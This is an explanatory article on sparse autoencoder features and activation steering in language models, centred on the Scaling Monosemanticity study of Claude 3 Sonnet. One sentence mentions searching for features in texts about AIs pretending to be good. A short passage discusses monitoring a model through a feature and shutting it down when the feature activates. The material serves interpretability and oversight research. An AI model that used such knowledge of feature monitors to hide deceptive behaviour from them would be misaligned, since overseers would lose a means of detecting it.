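# Locating and Steering Features for Abstract Concepts in Language Models

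## Features and how they are extracted

A feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one concept. The concept may be concrete, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or abstract, such as secrecy, honesty or an error in a computer program. Researchers find features by analysing the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They can then steer the model, which means turning a feature up or down while the model runs, to see whether the output changes to match. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations.

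*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a commercial model, extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The model is now old, but later work still builds on or corrects the study.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which outsiders can download and study, each vector has fewer than 5,000 numbers. Anthropic did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

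Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

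$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ holds the vectors, one per token, that enter layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ holds the vectors that leave it. (They drop a rescaling step for simplicity.) This running vector is the residual stream. Halfway through the model it equals the token's starting vector plus whatever every earlier layer has added, which makes it a natural place to look for anything the model has computed so far. The numbers in it, like all the numbers a network computes internally for a given input, are activations.

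### Neurons and directions

A neuron is one number in the hidden layer of an MLP. To compute it, the MLP takes a weighted sum of its input and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because that function acts on each neuron separately, it is reasonable to ask what a single neuron responds to. The question makes little sense for a single entry of the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a linear transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but whose entries all mean something different.

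Individual neurons proved hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and legal citations, an observer can't tell from its value alone which of the two is present. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons responding to only one thing were rare in large language models, and most researchers looked for another unit to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since made a case for interpreting neurons directly.

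The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the strength of the concept is how far the vector extends along that direction. When several concepts are present, their contributions add up. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to thousands of sliders that the model sets anew for each input.

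Early support for the idea that models represent concepts as directions came from word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers found in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same direction separates the male word from the female word in both pairs. A difference-of-means vector applies the same kind of subtraction to whole texts. It is the average activation on examples that contain a concept minus the average on examples that lack it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept. When a linear probe works well, some direction tracks the concept.

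The hypothesis comes in a strong form (all features are directions) and a weak one (some are). The strong form looks false, since Lee and colleagues list transformers that represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is little help in predicting whether a new concept will have a direction. Results also depend heavily on choosing the right concept to look for. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but the researchers had at first probed for the wrong concept. Probes and difference-of-means vectors both carry this risk because they require a concept chosen in advance.

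### More concepts than dimensions

A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more than $n$ concepts by using directions that are *almost* at right angles, whose number can grow exponentially with $n$. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions then look slightly active too. This interference is low if most features are absent most of the time.

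In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a very small example in which one number represents two features. "French" adds 1 to the number and "about law" subtracts 1, so +1 means French, −1 means law, and 0 means neither. The encoding fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to 0. If each is present independently in 1% of inputs, both are present in one input in 10,000.

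Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They gave tiny networks five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

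It is harder to establish whether large language models do the same. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it, because they can also arise in a network that has enough neurons for all its features, as Barez and colleagues note. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the hypothesis so that a feature may occupy several dimensions, which allows circular features.

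### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses are roughly right, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and a researcher knows neither the directions nor the amount of each. Recovering both from many examples is a problem called sparse dictionary learning, which researchers applied to natural images in the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that solves it approximately. Anthropic's interpretability team showed in 2023 that an SAE could extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know whether the method would also work on a full-sized model.

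An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + a_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $D$ entries, rescaled so that its squared length averages $D$. $F$ is the number of features, which the researcher chooses and which is much larger than $D$. The encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, together with the offset $a_i$, determines when feature $i$ is active, and $f_i$ is its strength. The decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that the feature adds. $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant offset and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these vectors and offsets to make the loss $L$ small:

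$$L = \Big\langle\, |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over the training activations, and the vertical bars for the length of a vector. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty (5 for Claude 3 Sonnet). The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise training could halve every strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A feature's direction is its decoder vector scaled to length one, and its activation is $f_i$ times that vector's original length. The full set of features is called the SAE's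 dictionary.

A toy dictionary shows the arithmetic. Let $D=3$ and $F=4$, set $\mathbf{c}$ to zero, and give each feature the same vector of length one in encoder and decoder:

- French: (1, 0, 0)
- bridges: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- cooking: (−0.6, 0, −0.8)
- formal tone: (0, 0.8, −0.6), with an encoder offset of −0.5; the other offsets are zero

For $\mathbf{x} = (3,\ 1.6,\ 1.3)$, French has a strength of 3 and bridges has a strength of 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 2. Cooking comes out at −2.84, which ReLU turns into 0, and formal tone comes out at 1.28 − 0.78 − 0.5 = 0. The reconstruction from the two active features is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). The error is (0, 0.4, −0.3), with a squared length of 0.25. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so the loss is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

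The penalty also pushes feature strengths below their correct values. In the same example, lowering the strength of French from 3 to 2.95 raises the squared error to 0.2525 but reduces the penalty to 0.495, so the total loss falls to 0.7475. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs. Newer designs don't penalize strength. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero. A transcoder has the same kind of sparse layer, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates a step of computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs a vector.

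The loss does not measure what a feature means, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate the feature most and label it. Researchers then test the label by clamping the feature to a chosen value.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They also suspected that some features are spread across several layers. The residual stream adds the earlier layers' contributions together, which helps capture these features unless later layers complete them. The training data was text resembling part of the model's pretraining data, without images or conversations in the finished model's chat format.

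| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. In the largest dictionary, that is less than one feature in 100,000.

A feature counted as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary eight times larger had only about four times as many live features, because a larger share of its features were dead. A feature for a very rare concept could also count as dead, but the training method is a more likely cause, since Shi and colleagues report that a different method kept the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4.

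Most live features did not closely match any single neuron. The team compared a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in all preceding layers, and for 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the explanations to predict activations on new text. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

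### What the reconstruction leaves out

All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, meaning that the average squared reconstruction error was at most 35% of the activation vectors' average squared distance from their mean. Part of the remaining error surely comes from features that the dictionaries lack, since Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set. Shrinkage accounts for some more, and the rest may be structure that no short sum of fixed directions captures well.

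*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found that it does not look like random noise. A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and 70–95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained as the dictionary grows. That figure is an extrapolation, but it suggests that larger dictionaries alone will not eliminate the error.

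A component with 35% of the variance does not necessarily account for 35% of the model's behaviour, and a small remainder could in principle hold something important. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features for a high-variance direction which hardly affected the output after the first token. In another experiment, researchers isolated a component that held only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector. When they swapped it for the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

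A good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features either. Shi and colleagues report a test on synthetic data built from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, much like the Claude dictionaries, but recovered only 3 of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in the same setting, so recovery depends heavily on the SAE's design. Researchers don't know the true directions in a real model, but they can check whether two SAEs agree. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs that start from different random seeds often share fewer than half their features, and the frequent and semantically clear ones are the most likely to reappear.

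## Finding, naming and steering a feature

A dictionary holds too many features to inspect one by one, so a researcher studying one concept has to search for a feature that might represent it, label the feature, check the label against more text, and then steer the model with the feature. Templeton and colleagues followed these steps with a feature in their 34M dictionary that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature is a good first example because a bridge is much easier to recognise in a text than honesty or secrecy.

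### Searching a dictionary

The simplest way to search for a feature is to run one short prompt through the model, pick a token, and list the features with the highest activations on that token. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases involving "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All five fit the prompt, so the researcher needs other texts to tell them apart.

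The top features on a prompt often reflect its punctuation, syntax or particular words rather than its subject. Templeton and colleagues therefore also used sets of prompts. They kept the features that were active on every prompt with the concept and dropped any that were also active on prompts without it. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, such as a range of texts about AIs pretending to be good. To find a feature for security vulnerabilities in code, the team trained a linear classifier on feature activations from secure and vulnerable programs and looked for features that separated the two.

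Negative prompts mattered most with images, because some features were active on many pictures regardless of content. After the team excluded every feature active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the same one they had found with text.

A useful feature can also help researchers find others, because features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. Researchers measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

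The number of features for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. The 1M dictionary has a single San Francisco feature, the 4M dictionary has two in its place, and the 34M dictionary has eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. Because of it, a search in a large dictionary may find a feature for only part of the concept the researcher had in mind.

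### Attribution and ablation

These searches find features that are active when a concept is present, but an active feature may have little effect on what the model writes next. Attribution estimates that effect. To choose the next token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. The researcher picks a target token and a baseline token to compare it with, then estimates how much one feature contributes to the target's lead. At a given token position,

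$$\text{attribution} = a\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}), \qquad \mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,(\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}})$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation at that position (the letter no longer stands for an encoder offset), $\mathbf{d}$ is its direction, with length one, and the two $\ell$s are the logits. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ gives the rate at which the lead changes as each entry of the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ changes. Turning the feature off would subtract $a\mathbf{d}$ from $\mathbf{x}$, so the lead would fall by about $a(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g})$. The bridges feature in the toy dictionary had a direction of (0, 0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 2. If $\mathbf{g}$ were (1, 0.5, 0.25), its attribution would be 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.

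Attribution is an approximation because the later layers of the model do not respond linearly. Ablation measures the full effect: the researcher sets the feature's activation to zero at that position, runs the rest of the model, and records how the logits change. This requires a separate run for every active feature at every position, while attribution needs only one gradient calculation for all of them. Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to choose which features to ablate.

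The main example was a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correct answer is Sacramento, and the baseline was Albany, the wrong capital the model was most likely to name. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the facts a person would use to get from the player to the answer. A search by activation would have missed some of them, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th in activation across the prompt and the California feature 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

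The team also looked at a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete "John feels". Across the two prompts, ablation effects correlated with attribution at about 0.81 and with activation at only 0.12. So activation is a poor predictor of which features affect the answer, at least on these prompts.

This evidence comes from only two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. With other baseline tokens, the same methods sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or place names. I find their follow-up more persuasive than the example, if only because it could easily have failed. When they asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, while the California and Los Angeles features, which are irrelevant to that question, had little effect.

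Later work at Anthropic often starts from the model's behaviour. Researchers find a transcript in which a model does something concerning, then look for the important features that were active in it. Der, Kamath and Thompson point out that this is difficult in practice because an SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret.

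### From examples to a label

To name a feature, Templeton and colleagues ran two public collections of text, The Pile and Common Crawl, through the model and gathered the 20 passages that activated the feature most. They also drew random passages from evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the feature's maximum. Neither collection contained conversations in Claude's chat format, so the examples may poorly represent features that matter mainly in chat.

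A person can read such passages for a few hundred features, but not for millions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline that uses a language model instead. Llama 3.1 70B receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of the feature. A scoring model then applies the description to other excerpts. In a test called detection, it judges whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In a test called fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Human ratings of the descriptions correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

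Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. Scoring the labels by fuzzing, with the same model and 100 excerpts per feature, would cost about $6,800, over thirty times as much.

Some features are hard to label from the texts that activate them. An excerpt of 32 tokens is too short for a feature that depends on a long passage. Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple description. So they also scored descriptions against text that the model wrote while they steered the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, on average, than features with high ones. Two features with similar labels can also have different effects when steered.

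### Scoring specificity

A feature is specific if its concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues measured this for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. For each one, Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 passages that activated the feature, with the activating text highlighted, and rated how well the proposed description fitted:

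- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part far from the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

Passages that strongly activated a feature fitted its description very well, and the ratings fell as activations weakened. Nearly all strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The team picked these four features because they were easy to describe, so the scores don't represent the whole dictionary. On random samples, features again did better than neurons.

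### Do labels describe weak activations?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the study appeared, objected to naming features after their strongest examples. It compared the Golden Gate Bridge feature's label to calling water "the drowning liquid", and estimated by eye from a graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. At the median activation, Claude 3 Opus had rated the text irrelevant to the bridge.

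The objection matters most for monitoring. Suppose an operator shuts a model down whenever a code error feature becomes active. If most of the feature's activations are unrelated to code errors, most of the alarms will be false. A higher threshold removes false alarms but also misses some real errors.

Templeton and colleagues argued in the study that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and they did not expect very weak ones to mean much. Rounding small activations down to zero could make features more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. They also listed reasons why a weak activation might not fit the label. An activation's strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the features badly, overlapping directions may interfere, or the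 label may be slightly wrong.

A commenter on the post suggested weighting each activation by its strength instead of counting them all equally. For example, if a feature has 90 activations of strength 0.2 and 10 of strength 3, the strong ones are 10% of the count but 62.5% of the total strength (30 out of 48). The commenter added that small activations still affect the model's predictions, so a researcher can't ignore them.

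Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects labels. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts where the feature was inactive, but their accuracy dropped sharply on weak activations. Labels written from the whole range were more accurate on weak activations, though some were too broad to be informative. The objection therefore seems correct about labels, and sampling more widely only partly fixes the problem. Wider sampling has still become common. For example, *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated labelling, divides each feature's activating examples into four bands of strength and takes five from each.

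For steering, the objection has less force, because researchers usually set the feature far above the range where the label stops fitting.

### Sensitivity

A feature's sensitivity is the share of relevant texts that activate it. Even a perfectly specific feature can have low sensitivity. For example, a feature for harmful requests could activate only on harmful requests and still miss half of them. Templeton and colleagues did not measure sensitivity systematically because, they explained, it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. A feature may also stand for something narrower than its label, so its failure to activate on a text may show only that the label is too broad. Both problems get worse as concepts become more abstract. As a basic check, the team tested the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the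 bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024) followed up with a method that filters existing text for relevant passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer.

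Flaws in the generated texts don't seem to explain the failures. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, judged 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of excerpts that did activate it.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active in its place. These averages cover only fairly common features that respond to short excerpts. In the million-feature dictionaries, this filter removed up to 79% of the features sampled, so the sensitivity of most features there is unknown.

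### Concepts without a feature

Sometimes a search fails because the dictionary has no feature for the concept. Templeton and colleagues checked coverage by giving the model a prompt that ended in the name of a concept and taking the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically described the concept. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the 34M dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

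Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. Chemical elements mentioned frequently in the data almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. Across elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features.

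The reconstruction may still represent New York City even if no single feature does. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify it. But a researcher would then have no single feature to monitor or steer.

The LessWrong post also questioned whether SAEs find the same concepts consistently. It compared the study's lists of safety-related features from two dictionaries, and found rough counterparts in the 34M list for only 7 of 22 features in the 1M list. This is weak evidence, because the lists were samples. One commenter gave an 80% chance of finding some of the missing counterparts with full access to the dictionary.

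### Steering by clamping

To steer a feature, Templeton and colleagues first split the residual stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the error that the reconstruction leaves:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

The feature contributes $a\mathbf{d}$ to the reconstruction. If $\mathbf{r}$ is everything else in the reconstruction, then $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{r} + a\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e}$. Clamping replaces the activation $a$ with a chosen number $c$ and keeps $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ as they were:

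$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{r} + c\,\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c-a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

The later layers then run on $\mathbf{x}'$. If the researchers discarded $\mathbf{e}$, the output could change even when $c = a$, so they could not tell the effect of the feature from the effect of a poor reconstruction.

For a worked example, take the direction of the toy bridges feature, $\mathbf{d}$ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), give its encoder an offset of −0.6, and suppose that its highest observed activation is 4. For $\mathbf{x}$ = (2, 1, 0), the encoder computes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the feature is inactive. Clamping it to 3 times its maximum means setting $c$ = 12:

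$$\mathbf{x}' = (2,\ 1,\ 0) + 12\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (2,\ 8.2,\ 9.6)$$

For $\mathbf{x}$ = (2, 2.8, 2.4), the encoder computes 1.68 + 1.92 − 0.6 = 3, so the feature is active. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum means setting $c$ = −20:

$$\mathbf{x}' = (2,\ 2.8,\ 2.4) + (-20-3)\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (2,\ -11,\ -16)$$

An encoder with a ReLU never produces a negative activation, but a researcher can still choose a negative $c$, which pushes the vector in the opposite direction.

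Clamping is one of several ways to change a vector along a direction. Ablation is clamping with $c = 0$. Additive steering adds the same multiple of $\mathbf{d}$ whatever the current activation is, so it needs no encoder and also works with a difference-of-means vector. Multiplicative steering scales the current activation, so it has no effect where the feature is inactive. The table applies each operation to the two vectors from the example.

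| Operation | New vector | From (2, 1, 0), where $a$ = 0 | From (2, 2.8, 2.4), where $a$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping to 12 | $\mathbf{x} + (12-a)\mathbf{d}$ | (2, 8.2, 9.6) | (2, 8.2, 9.6) |
| Ablation | $\mathbf{x} - a\mathbf{d}$ | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Adding 12 | $\mathbf{x} + 12\mathbf{d}$ | (2, 8.2, 9.6) | (2, 10, 12) |
| Multiplying by 4 | $\mathbf{x} + 3a\mathbf{d}$ | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 8.2, 9.6) |

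The two starting vectors differ only in how strongly the feature is present. Clamping and ablation remove that difference, additive steering preserves it, and multiplicative steering increases it.

### How far to turn a feature

Templeton and colleagues clamped the chosen feature at every token position of every input. The strength they needed varied by feature, and they typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum observed activation. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

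Interesting results usually required setting the feature to values outside the range it reached on the SAE's training data. The team suspected this was because they changed only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge would presumably also activate features for San Francisco, bridges and landmarks, so a single feature may have to be unnaturally strong to make up for the missing ones. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it in the study. Activations this extreme also make it harder to infer what the feature does in normal use.

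### Golden Gate Claude

When the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped the transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The team had chosen both labels by reading texts in which the features were active, but they steered in conversations where the features were inactive. The steering therefore tested the labels in new situations, and the model's responses matched the labels. The study presents these results as individual examples, without success rates.

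In May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to most queries, even when it was not directly relevant. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic changed only the model's activations as it ran, without adding instructions to the prompt or training the model further. The demonstration also showed that clamping a feature at every token is imprecise, because it affects conversations unrelated to the feature's concept.

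## The code error feature

Templeton and colleagues looked in code for features that represent abstract concepts, because one can state precisely whether a piece of code is correct. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could respond to little more than a name and its translations, but an error in a program has no such name. It may be a misspelt variable, a division by zero or a string passed where a number belongs, and the text around it rarely mentions that anything is wrong. The main example is feature 1M/1013764 (number 1,013,764 in the 1M dictionary), which they labelled "code error".

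### What activates the feature

The team began with an interactive Python session, in which the user types code after the marker `>>>` and Python prints the result underneath:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The feature became active at the misspelt variable and stayed active almost continuously afterward. It also responded to the same misspelling in C and in Scheme, a language whose syntax looks quite different. It did not respond to the typo "turn rihgt" in an English message asking for help with directions.

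The feature also activates on errors that don't involve a misspelling, such as `1 / 0` and a function call to print "hello" −1 times. Among the texts that activated it, the team found programs that overflowed an array, asserted that 1 equals 2, added a string to an integer, wrote to a null pointer, or exited with a nonzero code, which signals failure. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors, but did not claim that it covers all of them. They suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of code error.

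### Steering in both directions

To see whether the feature also affects the output, the team clamped it while the model continued a Python session. They first used a correct version of `add` and set the feature to 3 times its maximum. After `add(1, 2)`, the model printed a traceback, the report Python gives when a program fails. It ended with a TypeError for using `+` on two integers, which Python actually allows. The invented traceback included a file path with a real person's name, which the team redacted.

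They then used the version with the misspelt variable. Without steering, the model correctly predicted an undefined-variable error for `rihgt`. With the feature set to −5 times its maximum, it printed 3, the answer the code would have given without the bug.

In the last experiment, the team added another `>>>` to the end of the buggy session, so that the model had to continue with a new line of code. With the feature again set to −5 times its maximum, the model rewrote the function without the misspelling. Templeton and colleagues call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt, but they take it as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs.

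### Three readings of the feature

The "code error" feature might represent that the code is wrong, as its label suggests, or it might instead detect typos or signal that an error message is coming. Such a signal would help a language model predict text, because faulty code in a terminal session is usually followed by an error message.

| Result | Typo detector | Error message coming | Code judged wrong |
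|---|---|---|---|
| Active on "rihgt" in three programming languages | fits | fits | fits |
| Inactive on "rihgt" in English | conflicts | fits | fits |
| Active on `1 / 0` | conflicts | fits | fits |
| Active on printing "hello" −1 times | conflicts | doubtful | fits |
| Active on nonzero exit codes | conflicts | fits | doubtful |
| Turned up: invents a traceback | doubtful | fits | fits |
| Turned down: prints 3 | fits | fits | fits |
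| Turned down, new line of code: removes the bug | fits | doubtful | fits |

The typo reading is clearly wrong. The other two are much harder to tell apart, and the most striking steering results don't distinguish them. If the feature means that an error message is coming, turning it up should produce a traceback, and turning it down should remove the traceback and leave the next most likely output of `add(1, 2)`, which is 3.

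Python runs the call with −1 without an error, but the loop runs zero times and nothing is printed. So the feature was active on code that makes no sense but produces no error message, which favours the judgement reading. However, Claude 3 Sonnet may have wrongly expected an error there, and the study does not show what the model predicted. Nonzero exit codes are evidence against the judgement reading, since a program that exits with a nonzero code because its input file is missing may be working as intended.

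The rewritten function is the best evidence that the feature represents a judgement about the code. The text after `>>>` is something a user types, so no error message should come next, yet steering the feature still changed what the model wrote. However, the study compares the rewritten function with the unsteered output for the original prompt, which lacks the extra `>>>`. The unsteered model might also have retyped the function correctly if it had been given the extra marker.

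Two further tests would help to show whether the feature judges code or predicts error messages. Code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing, such as a function called `add` that subtracts, should activate a feature that judges code but not one that predicts error messages. Correct code that raises an error on purpose should do the opposite. The study shows neither kind of example. Nearly all its examples are errors that a compiler or interpreter would report, so it establishes a feature for code that fails visibly, in several languages and in many different ways.

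### A feature for addition

The evidence is clearer for a second code feature, 1M/697189, which is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on the function name `bar` when the team defined `bar` to add its two inputs, but not when they defined it to multiply them.

In the next test, the addition was one function call away. Both versions of the program contained a function `foo` that adds and a function `goo` that multiplies. `bar` called `foo` in one version and `goo` in the other, and the feature was active on `bar` only in the first. A detector for nearby plus signs would fail this test because both versions contain the same plus sign. To pass, the model has to carry information from the definition of `foo` through `bar` to the line that uses `bar`.

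The addition feature also seems to take part in the calculation. It was among the ten features with the strongest attribution when the model computed the result of code with an addition function. For the steering test, the team asked the model what a program would print if `foo` returned `x * y` and the program called `foo(1, 2)`. The unsteered model answered 2. With the feature set to 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that `foo` returns the sum of its inputs.

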